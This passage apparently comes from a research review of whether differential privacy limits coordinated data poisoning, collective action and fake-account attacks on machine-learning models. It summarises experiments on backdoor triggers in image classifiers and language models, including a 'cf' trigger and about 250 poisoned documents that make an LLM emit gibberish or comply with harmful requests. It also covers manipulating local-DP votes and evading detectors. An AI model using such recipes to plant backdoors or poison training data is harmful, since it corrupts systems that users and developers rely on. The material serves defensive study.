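The theorem gives a lower bound on the group's success. Doubling σ lowers this bound, but a group with a better strategy might exceed it at either value of σ. The theorem therefore can't show that private training prevents a group from steering the model.

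The floor is also very low for large networks. Because clipping keeps B at or below C/D, the formula guarantees progress only if the batch is larger than about σ times the square root of the number of parameters. For ResNet-18 with σ = 1, that is more than 3,300 examples. The floor is this low partly because the proof adds up the noise from different steps as though it all pointed the same way. Independent noise partly cancels, so the real penalty over a long run should be much smaller.

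The proof also has a weakness in the other direction. It assumes that the group can redirect the gradients anywhere on the line to its target, but noise pushes the model off that line. The theorem is best read as a guide to which settings help or hurt a group, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how many people the group needs.

### The experiments

Solanki and colleagues looked for that number by experiment. They trained classifiers on four datasets: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, the résumés that Hardt and colleagues had used, and Bank Marketing, a table of bank clients that records whether each signed up for a term deposit. They trained the MNIST and bank models from scratch. The photograph and résumé models started from networks already trained on public data, so the group could influence only their private fine-tuning.

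They tested six privacy budgets from ε = 1 to ε = 15, with δ = 0.00001, and compared them with ordinary training. They ran each combination of settings with three random seeds. Solanki's (2025) master's thesis on the same project, *Algorithmic Collective Action under Differential Privacy*, reports 18 group sizes and three clipping thresholds, for a total of 1,026 training runs per dataset and type of signal.

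The group changed both the data and the labels. It marked images by altering a small patch in one corner or by slightly changing every other pixel in every other row, and relabelled them as the digit 8 or as a ship. A group counted as successful when nearly all marked test examples received its label.

The critical mass rose with stricter privacy at all three clipping thresholds. The critical masses for private training are not listed, but the plotted curves extend to groups of about 30% of the data for images, 40% for résumés and 12% for bank records. This suggests that the critical mass under the strictest privacy budgets was at least 1% or so of the data. *Algorithmic Collective Action Directed at Fair and Private Learning Algorithms*, a poster by Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, reports a critical mass of around 0.1%, or some 50 to 60 images, for ordinary training on MNIST.

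At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the simple group formula gives no limit for groups of 13 or more records. The private models on MNIST needed a larger group than ordinary training did, so they withstood at least several times as many coordinated records as the guarantee covers. The number they can withstand probably depends heavily on the signal. On CIFAR-10, Solanki found that switching from the patch to the grid pattern substantially reduced the critical mass. Solanki did not search for the best possible signal, so a group that did might need even fewer people.

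Clipping alone also seems to hinder the group. On the poster, a lower clipping threshold meant a larger critical mass on MNIST. A likely reason is that a marked image with the wrong label starts out with an unusually long gradient, because the label contradicts what the model has learned from everyone else. Clipping would then shorten the group's gradients more than those from honest examples.

The poster also reports an experiment with a different training method designed for fairness, which minimizes the error on whichever subgroup the model currently serves worst. On a set of bird photographs, that method reduced the size of the group needed to steer the model. It gives small groups more weight in training, roughly the opposite of what clipping does.

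The results with private training may not apply directly to other systems. Each dataset had a fixed size, so the group's size and its share of the data always rose together, and the experiments can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of honest data. If noise was the main obstacle, a group with the same share of a much larger dataset should be able to steer the model more easily. The experiments also gave the group control over labels, which Solanki acknowledges is difficult in practice. Nobody tested the text-only strategy with private training, and even without privacy it required several times as many résumés.

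The critical mass is also defined at nearly 100% success, which is a demanding target. A group that wanted to change only a fifth of the predictions might need far fewer members, but this measure doesn't show how many.

### What the company loses

The table gives each model's accuracy on unmarked test data, with the median clipping threshold. For résumés, accuracy counts each of the ten skills as a separate yes-or-no answer.

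| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 61% | 49% | 44% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank Marketing | 82% | 82% | 83% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company can't use differential privacy to prevent significant collective influence without making its model uncompetitive. Their CIFAR-10 results support this best, but part of the accuracy loss in those results came from the choice of clipping threshold. With the lowest of the three thresholds, accuracy at ε = 1 was 57% instead of 44%.

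On the other datasets, going from ε = 15 to ε = 1 lowered the model's score by two points on both MNIST and the bank records and not at all on the résumés, yet it raised the critical mass in each case. The résumé model had already lost ten points when private training was introduced. But a company that already trains privately, perhaps for legal reasons, could apparently make collective action harder on some tasks with little further loss in performance. The résumé score may hide some damage, since a model can score well by predicting that rare skills are absent.

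### Protection or a curb on influence

A larger critical mass makes manipulation harder, but it also hinders workers who have no other way to influence the system that ranks them.

Solanki and colleagues stress the second concern. They call privacy a possible "anti cooperation strategy" because a company could present it as protection for users while also using it to weaken organized users. They found no evidence of a company adopting DP for this purpose, but they cite related cases in which employers used privacy law as a reason to withhold workplace data from workers' representatives during collective bargaining.

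Privacy can also help a group's members. A worker who fears retaliation may be readier to take part if the trained model reveals little about any one person's data. Solanki and colleagues represent this trade-off with a simple cost model. The group's cost is

v/ε + αN(e^ε − 1)E,

where v reflects the difficulty of organizing, N is the number of people in the dataset and E is the greatest harm that a leak could do to one of them. Weak privacy makes organizing easier but exposes the members, so the group's total cost is lowest at some intermediate ε. The company has a similar formula, with lost accuracy in place of organizing costs. The constants in their illustration are arbitrary, so it shows only that a group would not always want the weakest privacy available.

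Organizing is hard even without noise. In a simple economic model from Hardt and colleagues, people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit of the group's success, while those who join get the full benefit minus the burden of joining, c. Joining is worthwhile only once success exceeds c/(1 − γ). If the burden is 0.3 and outsiders get half the benefit, success has to exceed 60% before anyone has a selfish reason to join. Private training increases the group size needed to reach that threshold, and someone has to recruit all the members who join before then.

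*Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that members' mistakes in carrying out the plan also reduce success, particularly when they affect the labels, so organizers may do better to train a small group well than to expand it. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives lower limits on each group's success when several groups act on one model at the same time. These limits depend on the groups' relative sizes and on how closely their goals align.

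A single actor with many fake accounts avoids most of these difficulties, so private training may hinder a legitimate campaign more than it hinders an impostor.

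## Fake accounts and falsified private reports

The easier it is to create extra accounts, the greater an impostor's advantage over an organizer who has to recruit real people. A system that doesn't check identities can't distinguish a thousand people from one person with a thousand accounts. Douceur (2002) argues in *The Sybil Attack*, which gave the problem its name, that no practical protocol can make up for the missing check.

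Douceur studies peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or run calculations for one another. Such networks often give the same task to several machines in case some are hostile, but this helps only if the machines have different owners. A computer on the network receives only messages, which don't directly show who owns the machines that sent them. To check whether two identities are distinct, it can ask a trusted agency, test them itself or rely on identities it has already accepted.

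A test has to require something that one machine could not do twice at the same time, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit, but it also has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore pass as ρ participants. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and claim any number of identities.

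Vouching has a similar weakness. If q existing identities must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets q false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordinated testing.

A company that trains a model is a central authority, so it can check its users. Douceur's argument implies that it must, and that puzzles and mutual vouching are poor substitutes. Douceur also warns against relying on an authority without noticing. Some systems identified machines by their internet addresses. This worked only because central bodies assigned the addresses, and a proposed internet privacy feature would have removed much of that protection.

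### What a cap per user limits

Against one person with k accounts, a user-level guarantee weakens from ε to kε, just as it does against k conspirators.

The caps that Chua and colleagues compare fail when accounts are free, because one person can get around them by opening more accounts. If a developer keeps at most 10 records per account, someone who wants 5,000 records in the training data needs 500 accounts. If the developer instead clips each account's average gradient to length C, 500 accounts whose gradients point in the same direction can together contribute up to 500C to a training step that includes them all.

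Fake accounts can be cheap. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) quotes underground prices of $0.004 to $0.03 for a Hotmail account and $0.03 to $0.50 for a Google account with a verified phone number. At those prices, the 500 accounts would cost $2 to $15 without phone verification and $15 to $250 with it. An attacker would need about 52,600 fake accounts to make up 5% of all accounts on a service with a million genuine users, which would cost roughly $1,600 to $26,000 with verification. These prices are years old, and a buyer of that many accounts might pay more or attract attention, but they suggest that phone verification makes fake accounts more expensive but still affordable.

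An attacker with $100 could buy 200 accounts at 50 cents each. Even a very strict guarantee of ε = 0.01 per account would then amount to ε = 2 for the attacker's accounts combined. A user-level guarantee limits a person's influence only to the extent that one person can't obtain many accounts.

### A private vote

In all the systems described so far, someone the users trust adds the noise. In local differential privacy, each user's own device randomizes their report before sending it, so the collector never sees the true value. The probability of sending any given report may differ by at most a factor of e^ε between any two true values. Cao and colleagues note that Google has used this method to learn which homepages people set in Chrome, and Apple has used it to find popular emojis.

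The simplest local method is randomized response, which Warner proposed in 1965 for sensitive survey questions. Suppose a developer asks 100,000 users whether its model should decline to give opinions on politics. Each device sends the user's true answer with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, p is about 73.1%. Any single "yes" could easily have come from a user who meant "no".

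If 40% of users favour yes, the collector should receive about 45.4% yes reports: 73.1% of the yes voters plus 26.9% of the no voters. Because the collector knows p, it can undo the average effect of the noise:

estimated yes share = (reported yes share − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

Here that is (45.4 − 26.9)/46.2, in percentage points, which gives back 40%.

Suppose that 5% of all users, who would otherwise have answered no, alter their software so that it always sends "yes". With unaltered software, 26.9% of them would have sent "yes" anyway, so the reported share rises by about 3.7 points. The correction divides that rise by 0.462, so the estimate goes up by 7.9 points, to 47.9%.

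At ε = 0.1, devices send the true answer only 52.5% of the time. The share of yes reports would therefore range from 47.5%, if everyone's true answer were no, to 52.5%, if everyone's were yes. The correction scales this five-point range up to 100 points, so when the same liars raise the raw share by 2.6 points, the estimate rises by 52.5 points, from 40% to 92.5%.

| ε | Chance of sending the true answer | A "yes" report counts as | A "no" report counts as | Shift from 5% liars |
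|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 100% | 1 vote | 0 votes | 5 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.16 | −0.16 | 5.8 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.58 | −0.58 | 7.9 points |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 2.54 | −1.54 | 12.7 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.5 | −9.5 | 52.5 points |

The middle columns show the cause of the damage. At ε = 0.1, the correction counts every "yes" report as 10.5 votes and every "no" report as minus 9.5. An honest yes voter sends "yes" slightly more often than "no", so their report counts as exactly one vote on average. A liar always sends "yes", which counts as 10.5 votes. If the liars instead gave their devices a false answer and let the software randomize it, they would shift the estimate by 5 points at any ε.

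The noise from honest users doesn't hide the attack. With 100,000 users and ε = 0.1, the estimate has a random error of about 3 points, while the attack shifts it by 52.5 points.

A trusted collector that received the raw votes could add noise once, to the total, so a fake yes would count as one vote at any ε. Stricter privacy would add more noise to the total and so reduce each liar's influence on the result, as it does in DP-SGD. Under local DP, stricter privacy increases each liar's influence, because the correction amplifies every report and liars need not add noise to theirs.

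The group privacy formula doesn't limit this attack because it applies only when people change their data and the randomized procedure still runs as designed. These attackers have replaced their part of the procedure. Whether a distorted vote changes the model depends on how the developer uses the result.

### Why a better local protocol can't fix this

Randomized response is only one protocol, and a cleverer one might seem likely to resist liars better. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that the weakness is general. Their results cover non-interactive protocols, in which each user sends one message and the collector doesn't reply with further questions. If m of n users are liars, no such protocol can estimate the average of yes-or-no answers with an error smaller than roughly

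(1/ε) · (1/√n + m/n).

The 1/√n term is the error that local privacy causes even when everyone is honest. The m/n term comes from the liars, who could add an error of only about m/n if they gave false answers but otherwise followed the protocol.

The proof starts from an earlier result that any ε-private way of randomizing a yes-or-no answer is equivalent to randomized response followed by further processing. A liar can therefore choose a randomized-response report, process it the same way and send the result. Cheu and colleagues then compare an evenly divided population containing m liars with an entirely honest population that leans towards yes. The two produce such similar collections of messages that no analysis can reliably tell them apart.

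The formal guarantee is modest. With at least 931 users, of whom at most an eighth lie, a protocol must have a large error with probability at least 1/78, either under attack or when all users are honest. The direct calculation in the voting example shows a much more reliable effect for randomized response.

Liars can do more damage when users choose from a long list. Cheu and colleagues consider a collector that estimates how often people type each of d words, and they measure the total error across all the words. Liars can cause an error of about (√d/ε) · (m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. They pick a random half of the words and send messages typical of people whose word is in that half. Because each private message reveals little about its word, messages from the two halves look nearly identical. Telling the halves apart is like running a yes-or-no vote with an ε smaller by a factor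 of about √d, which lets liars cause an error larger by about the same factor.

No protocol can give useful word frequencies once the share of users who lie reaches about ε/√d, where d is the number of words. Cheu and colleagues call this share the breakdown point. For 10,000 words, it is around 1% of users when ε = 1 and around 0.1% when ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Another of their cases is closer to model training. A developer can train a model by collecting a privately randomized gradient from each user and averaging them. If m of the n users lie, they can shift the average by about m/(εn) times the maximum length of one gradient, and useful accuracy is impossible once the share of liars is comparable to ε. Under the better protocols, this shift doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

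Two protocols that are equally accurate with honest users can differ greatly under attack. In one robust design for estimating word frequencies, the collector gives each user a random list containing +1 or −1 for every word. The user looks up the entry for their own word and sends that single value through randomized response. A liar controls only that one bit and can't choose the list. If users instead generate and send their own lists, the results are just as accurate when everyone is honest, but a liar can choose every entry. The possible damage grows by a factor of about the square root of the number of words, or 100 for 10,000 words.

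### Promoting chosen items

Cheu and colleagues ask how much liars can spoil an estimate. Cao and colleagues study attackers who want to make particular items look popular, which is closer to steering. They compare three protocols:

- kRR extends randomized response to a list. The device usually sends a random item and is only slightly more likely to send the true one.
- OUE sends a yes-or-no bit for every item and randomizes each bit.
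- OLH has the user pick a hash function, which sorts the items into a few groups, and send a randomized group number.

The best attack on kRR, OUE or OLH is to send whatever report supports the most target items. With 1,024 items, ε = 1, 5% fake users and one target item that 1% of genuine users hold, fake users who lie about their item but otherwise follow the protocol raise the target's estimated share by about 5 percentage points. The best attack raises it by about 16 points under OUE or OLH. Under kRR, the formula gives nearly 3,000 points, because each report of the target counts as almost 600 people after the correction for noise.

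An attacker can avoid an implausible result, such as an item appearing 30 times as common as the population allows, by using fewer accounts. Under kRR, about 335 fake users among a million genuine ones would be enough to raise an item's estimated frequency by a plausible 20 percentage points. For a single target at ε = 1, OUE and OLH are safer than kRR whenever the list has at least five items. An attacker with several targets gains more under OUE, since one report can support all of them.

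Cao and colleagues also attacked a protocol that finds the most popular items without estimating their exact shares. With 5% fake users, they put ten items of their choice into the top 15. Fake users who only lied about their items got none of the targets into the top 20, even when they made up 10% of all users. Changing ε had almost no effect in this experiment, so stricter privacy doesn't always make attacks more effective.

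*Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Mean and Variance* (2022) reports that attacks on estimates of averages and variances work better when privacy is weak, so weakening privacy is not a dependable defence. One possible reason the attacks work better is that less noise helps an attacker who wants to hit an exact value rather than push a number as far as it will go.

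### Spotting the false reports

The randomization that protects honest users also disguises liars, as *PEEL* (2025) points out. Detectors therefore look for patterns across many reports.

Cao and colleagues tested a detector that searched for sets of items that too many users supported together. On census data with 5% fake users and ten targets, it removed nearly all the fake reports under OUE and cut the attackers' combined gain from 158 points to almost nothing. It had no effect under OLH, where rescaling the estimates to be positive and add up to 100% still left a gain of 43 points. The detector also failed under OUE when each fake user supported only a random subset of the targets.

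Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, detected fake users more accurately by counting the ones in each report. With 1,024 items and ε = 1, an honest OUE report contains about 275 ones on average, but only around 3% of honest reports contain exactly 275. The existing attacks gave every fake report exactly that number to make it look normal, which creates a spike in the counts. A detector that looks for this spike typically scored about 0.8, compared with about 0.3 for the earlier detector, on a scale where 1 means finding every fake user without accusing anyone honest.

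Li and colleagues then varied the number of ones across the fake reports to match the pattern in honest reports, and their own detector's score fell to zero.

Their fallback adds up the estimated counts that are too large to be noise and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the number of users, without trying to identify who lied. Against the disguised attack at ε = 0.5, it was right in every test with at least 5% fake users. With 1%, it did little better than chance in six of nine combinations of dataset and protocol. After an alarm, the collector still has a contaminated dataset and must either repair it or collect the data again.

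Neither detector would help much with the vote on political opinions. Each report is a single bit that an honest user could have sent, and the yes and no estimates always add up to 100%. The result would be visibly impossible only if the yes estimate passed 100%, which would take about 5.7% liars at ε = 0.1 with 40% honest support.

Other defences work only under narrow conditions. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) criticizes several for relying on knowledge of the attacker's strategy and lacking a rigorous guarantee, so a new strategy may get around them. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) reports that two earlier defences don't work for protocols that count groups of three mutual friends in a social network, because these protocols collect each friendship only once, so there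 is no second report to compare it with.

### Moving the noise away from users

A more direct remedy is to stop liars from skipping the noise. Cheu and colleagues suggest checking that each device runs the correct software, or using cryptography to force correct randomization. A liar can then only give a false answer that still gets randomized, which brings the shift in the voting example back to 5 points.

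Another approach puts an intermediary, called a shuffler, between users and the collector. Users add some noise to their reports, encrypt them and send them to the shuffler, which mixes the reports so that the collector can't link any of them to a person. This anonymity lets users add less noise for the same overall ε, so the correction amplifies each report less. But it still amplifies them, and fake users can still leave out their noise.

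Fake or compromised accounts also weaken the privacy of a shuffled system. A collector that knows what some accounts sent can remove their reports from the mix, leaving fewer to hide the rest. *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2025) gives an example in which ε rises from 1 to 7.2 when the collector colludes with 60,000 of 600,000 users.

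Murakami and colleagues solve both problems by having users send their true answers in encrypted form, without noise. The shuffler can't read them. It discards some at random, adds a random number of encrypted dummy answers for each item and mixes everything together. The collector decrypts the result, subtracts the average number of dummies and allows for the discarded answers. Real and fake users now get the same noise from the same source. If fake accounts make up a share λ of the total and a share f of genuine users hold the target items, the most an attacker can gain is

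λ(1 − f),

which doesn't depend on ε. With 5% fake accounts and 40% genuine support, that is 3 points. Under randomized response at ε = 0.1, the same accounts would gain about 50.

In exchange, users have to trust that the shuffler and the collector don't work together. If they did, they could read every person's true answer, because no local noise protects it. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) describes a version that uses trusted processors, in which attackers can likewise only lie about their input.

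Most of this work concerns counting how many people hold each item. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang, 2026) presents a more general method that can add protection to any shuffled protocol for a class of questions called union-preserving queries. Training a neural network involves many rounds of high-dimensional gradients, so a defence designed for counts may not work there.

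Even a perfect defence of this kind leaves a fake account with the same influence as a genuine one. In Murakami and colleagues' formula, the attacker's gain rises with λ, and the developer can reduce λ only by making fake accounts harder to obtain or by finding and removing them.

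## Experiments on poisoning centrally trained private models

When a company holds the training data and adds the noise itself, contributors can influence the model only through the examples they submit, whereas in a local system they can also leave out the noise. In experiments on centrally trained models, private training has often blocked attacks by groups much larger than the privacy guarantee covers, but large enough groups have still succeeded.

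### Early attacks on simple models

Ma and colleagues built attacks to see how closely an attacker could approach their theoretical limit on expected cost. They attacked logistic and ridge regression, simple models that predict from a weighted sum of an example's features. They made these models private with either output perturbation, which trains the model normally and then adds noise to the finished weights, or objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the quantity that training minimizes.

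The attacker first chose which k records to change. The most effective method was to work out how it would alter the dataset if it could change every record at a small penalty, then pick the k records that changed the most. The attacker then adjusted those records in many small steps, each in a direction that reduced the expected cost.

In one test, an attacker tried to move the weights of a private model close to a chosen target. The model was trained at ε = 0.1 on 317 points in a plane. The attacker's loss is lower when the weights are closer to the target. Changing 10 points left this loss at 3.43, and changing all 317 reduced it to about 1.2. The theoretical lower bound for 317 changed points is practically zero. Part of the gap comes from the privacy noise, which scatters the trained weights around the target. A dataset that would produce exactly the target weights without noise had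 a loss of 2.12. The attack achieved a lower loss than that, apparently by choosing points that made the weights less sensitive to the noise.

The attacks also worked on medical and wine data. At ε = 0.1, changing up to 100 of 310 orthopaedic patients' records shifted the private models' predictions towards "normal" for ten patients with abnormal spines. At ε = 1, changing the records of 100 of 1,598 red wines, about 6%, substantially raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines. At that ε, the theory rules out a tenfold reduction in the attackers' cost function only for groups that control one or two records. Few real groups would know as much about the data and the training as these attackers did.

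### What clipping does without much noise

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested DP-SGD as a defence even at settings too weak to give useful privacy. They had noticed that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean ones and to point in different directions. The difference in length was greatest when they retrained a model that had already learned the clean data, because clean examples then produced only short gradients. When the poisoned examples carried a small white square as a trigger, the difference shrank as the model learned the trigger. Clipping should therefore hinder such an attack most early in training.

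The main test used logistic regression to tell dresses from coats in 10,800 small grey images. The researchers added mislabelled images equal to 40% of the clean data. This reduced accuracy by 2.8% with ordinary training and by 1.1% with gradients clipped to length 4. Adding noise as well gave no further benefit. Clipping didn't help against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which optimizes the poisoned examples using knowledge of the data and the model. Against this attack, clipping to length 2 increased the loss of accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%.

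Hong and colleagues' finding about noise covers only noise multipliers (σ) up to 0.1, whereas VaultGemma used about 0.61 and many private models use more. Their results show that clipping alone can weaken a crude attack, but they don't show what noise adds at levels that give real privacy.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used poisoning to measure how much privacy DP-SGD gives in practice. Group privacy limits how much a few records can change a model trained with a given ε, so if a few poisoned records change it more than that, the true ε must be larger. The researchers trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on data with a few poisoned records, counted how often each set showed a chosen effect, and calculated a lower bound on the true ε with 99% confidence. They tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 poisoned records and kept the highest bound.

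An ordinary image backdoor measures privacy loss poorly because it relies on long gradients, which clipping shortens. With clipping and no noise, when the true ε has no upper limit, it could show only that ε was at least 0.11. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed an attack that works with shorter gradients. It finds the direction in which honest examples vary least, places a poisoned example there and gives it the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. It then inserts identical copies of that example, whose gradients all point the same way. Small changes to the model in that direction are easy to detect because honest data have little effect there.

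On a small neural network that distinguished T-shirts from trousers, the new attack came much closer to the proven limit on ε. When every run started from the same weights, the researchers measured an ε of up to 0.15 against a limit of 1, up to 0.89 against 4 and up to 2.43 against 16. A handful of well-chosen records can therefore have a detectable effect, with a measured ε within a factor of seven of the limit.

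Random starting weights and tighter clipping often hid the effect. At a proven ε of 8 and the tightest clipping, the measured ε fell from 1.61 with fixed starting weights to 0.01 with the most variable ones. Even with no noise, and so no privacy guarantee, the same clipping and starting weights gave a measured ε of only 0.03. Training accuracy was 96% to 98% in every case. The usual calculation of ε does not include the clipping length or the random start, although both strongly affected how much a few records could change the model. A random start would offer much less protection when a developer fine-tunes a public model, because anyone can download the starting weights.

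The measured effect is also a weak form of influence. Jagielski and colleagues counted a model as poisoned if its response to the planted example crossed a threshold chosen to best separate the two sets of models. A small but consistent shift was enough to count as poisoning, even if no user would notice it.

### Triggers in image classifiers

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested whether private training could stop a backdoor trigger from working. They picked two classes at random, put a small patch in the corner of half the training images in one class, and relabelled those images as the other class. On CIFAR-10 this came to 2,500 images, or 5% of the training data. Without differential privacy, the patch changed the predicted label of 98.1% of test images from the first class on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST.

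With DP-SGD, more noise lowered both the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images, but the trade-off depended on other settings. Models trained with plain gradient descent resisted the trigger better than those trained with RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, but lost slightly more accuracy. The clipping length also mattered, though neither longer nor shorter was always better. Razmi and colleagues suspected that, with a low learning rate, heavy noise and a short clipping length, the model had learned the simple, repetitive trigger but hardly learned what ordinary images looked like. If so, private training would harm learning from clean images more than it harms the attack.

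Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, which protects privacy by dividing the private data among many separate "teacher" models. The teachers vote on labels for public images, and a "student" model learns from those images and the noisy vote counts. They used 200 teachers and treated a fifth of the training images as public, which left each teacher with about 200 CIFAR-10 images. If the poisoned images were spread evenly, each teacher would have received about ten of them.

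With so little material to learn a trigger from, some teachers would learn it and others would not, so they disagree when they vote on an image with the patch. PATE can discard any image on which too few teachers agree, and this threshold did the most to stop the attack while barely affecting accuracy. With a threshold of 180 votes out of 200 on CIFAR-10, the student rarely received the attackers' label for a patched image. The best results came with no noise in the votes, but PATE offers no differential privacy without that noise. Adding enough noise to bring ε down to 4 sharply reduced accuracy.

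The proof for Deep Partition Aggregation relies on the poison reaching only a minority of the models, but here it probably reached nearly every teacher. The protection came from each teacher learning the trigger poorly, so attackers might get past it with a trigger that is easier to learn.

The remaining two methods provide label differential privacy, which hides each example's label but treats the rest of the example as public. ALIBI adds noise to the labels and then partly corrects for that noise during training. LP-2ST uses a first round of training to decide which labels are plausible, then sometimes replaces a label with another plausible one. Both methods weaken the link between the patch and the attackers' label.

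Razmi and colleagues then reduced the attack to 10% of the class, or 500 CIFAR-10 images, and looked for the weakest privacy setting that held the attack success rate to 1% or less. Ordinary training reached 91.2% accuracy on clean data.

| Method | Largest ε that stopped the attack | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% | 140 seconds |
| PATE | no privacy guarantee | 85.0% | 220 seconds |
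| ALIBI | 2 (labels only) | 89.5% | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 (labels only) | 79.9% | 58 seconds |

DP-SGD blocked an attack using 500 coordinated images and lowered accuracy by less than three points. At ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, the simple group formula guarantees no protection against more than six such images. However, the model started from a network trained on public photographs, and the researchers retrained only its final layers, so the private training task was fairly easy.

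The label-only methods seem well suited to these attacks because the attackers had to change labels. But the methods' guarantee doesn't cover people who change only the content of their examples, such as job applicants who insert a mark in their own résumés.

### A backdoor in a language model

Image classifiers differ greatly from the models most people now use. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects others, and the paper's 2026 version includes a test on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using SST-2, a standard set of 67,349 labelled sentences. They trained only a small set of added parameters and a final layer that outputs the label.

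The researchers planted the backdoor by inserting the meaningless string "cf" at a random position in some training sentences and giving those sentences the attackers' label. They repeated each setting five times. The table shows how often "cf" made the finished model give that label to test sentences.

| Poisoned records | Share of training data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
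| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 1% | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned sentences, the attackers had almost complete control over triggered inputs under ordinary training and almost none under private training. A success rate of 2% or 4% may not be due to the trigger at all, since even the ordinary model misjudged about 4% of clean sentences. With 3,367 poisoned sentences, private training made almost no difference.

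Private training lowered accuracy by up to 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points at ε = 1, from 95.8% for a clean model trained without privacy. The looser privacy budget, ε = 8, gave nearly the same protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

Waheed and colleagues say that this pattern follows the group privacy bound, because protection holds for small groups and fades as they grow. The trend matches, but the model withstood far larger groups than the bound covers. If δ was about one divided by the number of records, the simple group formula guarantees no protection against 12 or more records at ε = 1, or 3 or more at ε = 8. The tighter accounting based on μ extends this only a little. At ε = 1, it would let about 18 records raise a success rate from 1% to 99%. The model withstood 67 records at both budgets, which at ε = 8 is more than 20 times the number at which the simple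 formula stops guaranteeing protection.

Most of the protection against poisoning therefore came from something other than the formal guarantee. The similar results at the two budgets suggest that clipping contributed, as it did in the experiments by Hong and colleagues and by Jagielski and colleagues. But the noise may have differed by much less than the eightfold gap in ε suggests, because ε rises steeply once the noise becomes small. Waheed and colleagues report no run with clipping alone, which would have distinguished the effect of clipping from that of noise.

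Private training raised the number of records needed for near-certain success at least tenfold, from 67 or fewer to between 673 and 3,367. That increase could defeat a small campaign, but it would be a modest obstacle to a single actor with fake accounts. At the old prices quoted by Cao and colleagues, 3,367 accounts with verified phone numbers would cost about $100 to $1,700. If the developer protects single records, as in this experiment, one prolific contributor could supply every poisoned sentence from a single account.

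ONION, a simpler defence than DP-SGD, did better against the largest group of attackers. It deletes words that make a sentence unnatural, as measured by a language model. It removed the trigger "cf" from every input that contained it, which kept the attack success rate near 8% whether the attackers had poisoned 6 sentences or 3,367. It also lowered accuracy by about two points. ONION probably succeeded because the trigger was obviously odd, and a group that used a natural phrase could expect fewer of its triggers to be removed. DP-SGD doesn't rely on the trigger being odd, but it gave no protection against "cf" once 5% of the records contained it.

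### A fixed number of documents

The 67 records that sufficed without privacy were 0.1% of a small dataset. For a model trained on hundreds of billions of words, 0.1% would be an enormous amount of text. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that size alone doesn't protect large models, at least in ordinary training without privacy.

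The experiments covered 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with normal text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

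About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack did not weaken even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

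This fits the earlier distinction between a group's size and its share, since even a large amount of honest text does little to counteract a rare trigger. The result may not hold for contested opinions.

None of these models were trained privately, and private training would add noise as a second obstacle. In the toy calculation for DP-SGD, the ratio of a group's push to the noise was kq√T/σ. Suppose a dataset grows twentyfold while the batch size, the noise multiplier and the number of passes through the data stay the same. Then q, the chance that a record enters a batch, falls to a twentieth of its earlier value and T, the number of steps, grows twentyfold, so the group needs about 4.5 times as many records for the same effect. If the developer also makes the batches 20 times larger, q and T don't change, and the group needs the same number of records as before. In both cases, the group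 needs a smaller share of the data.

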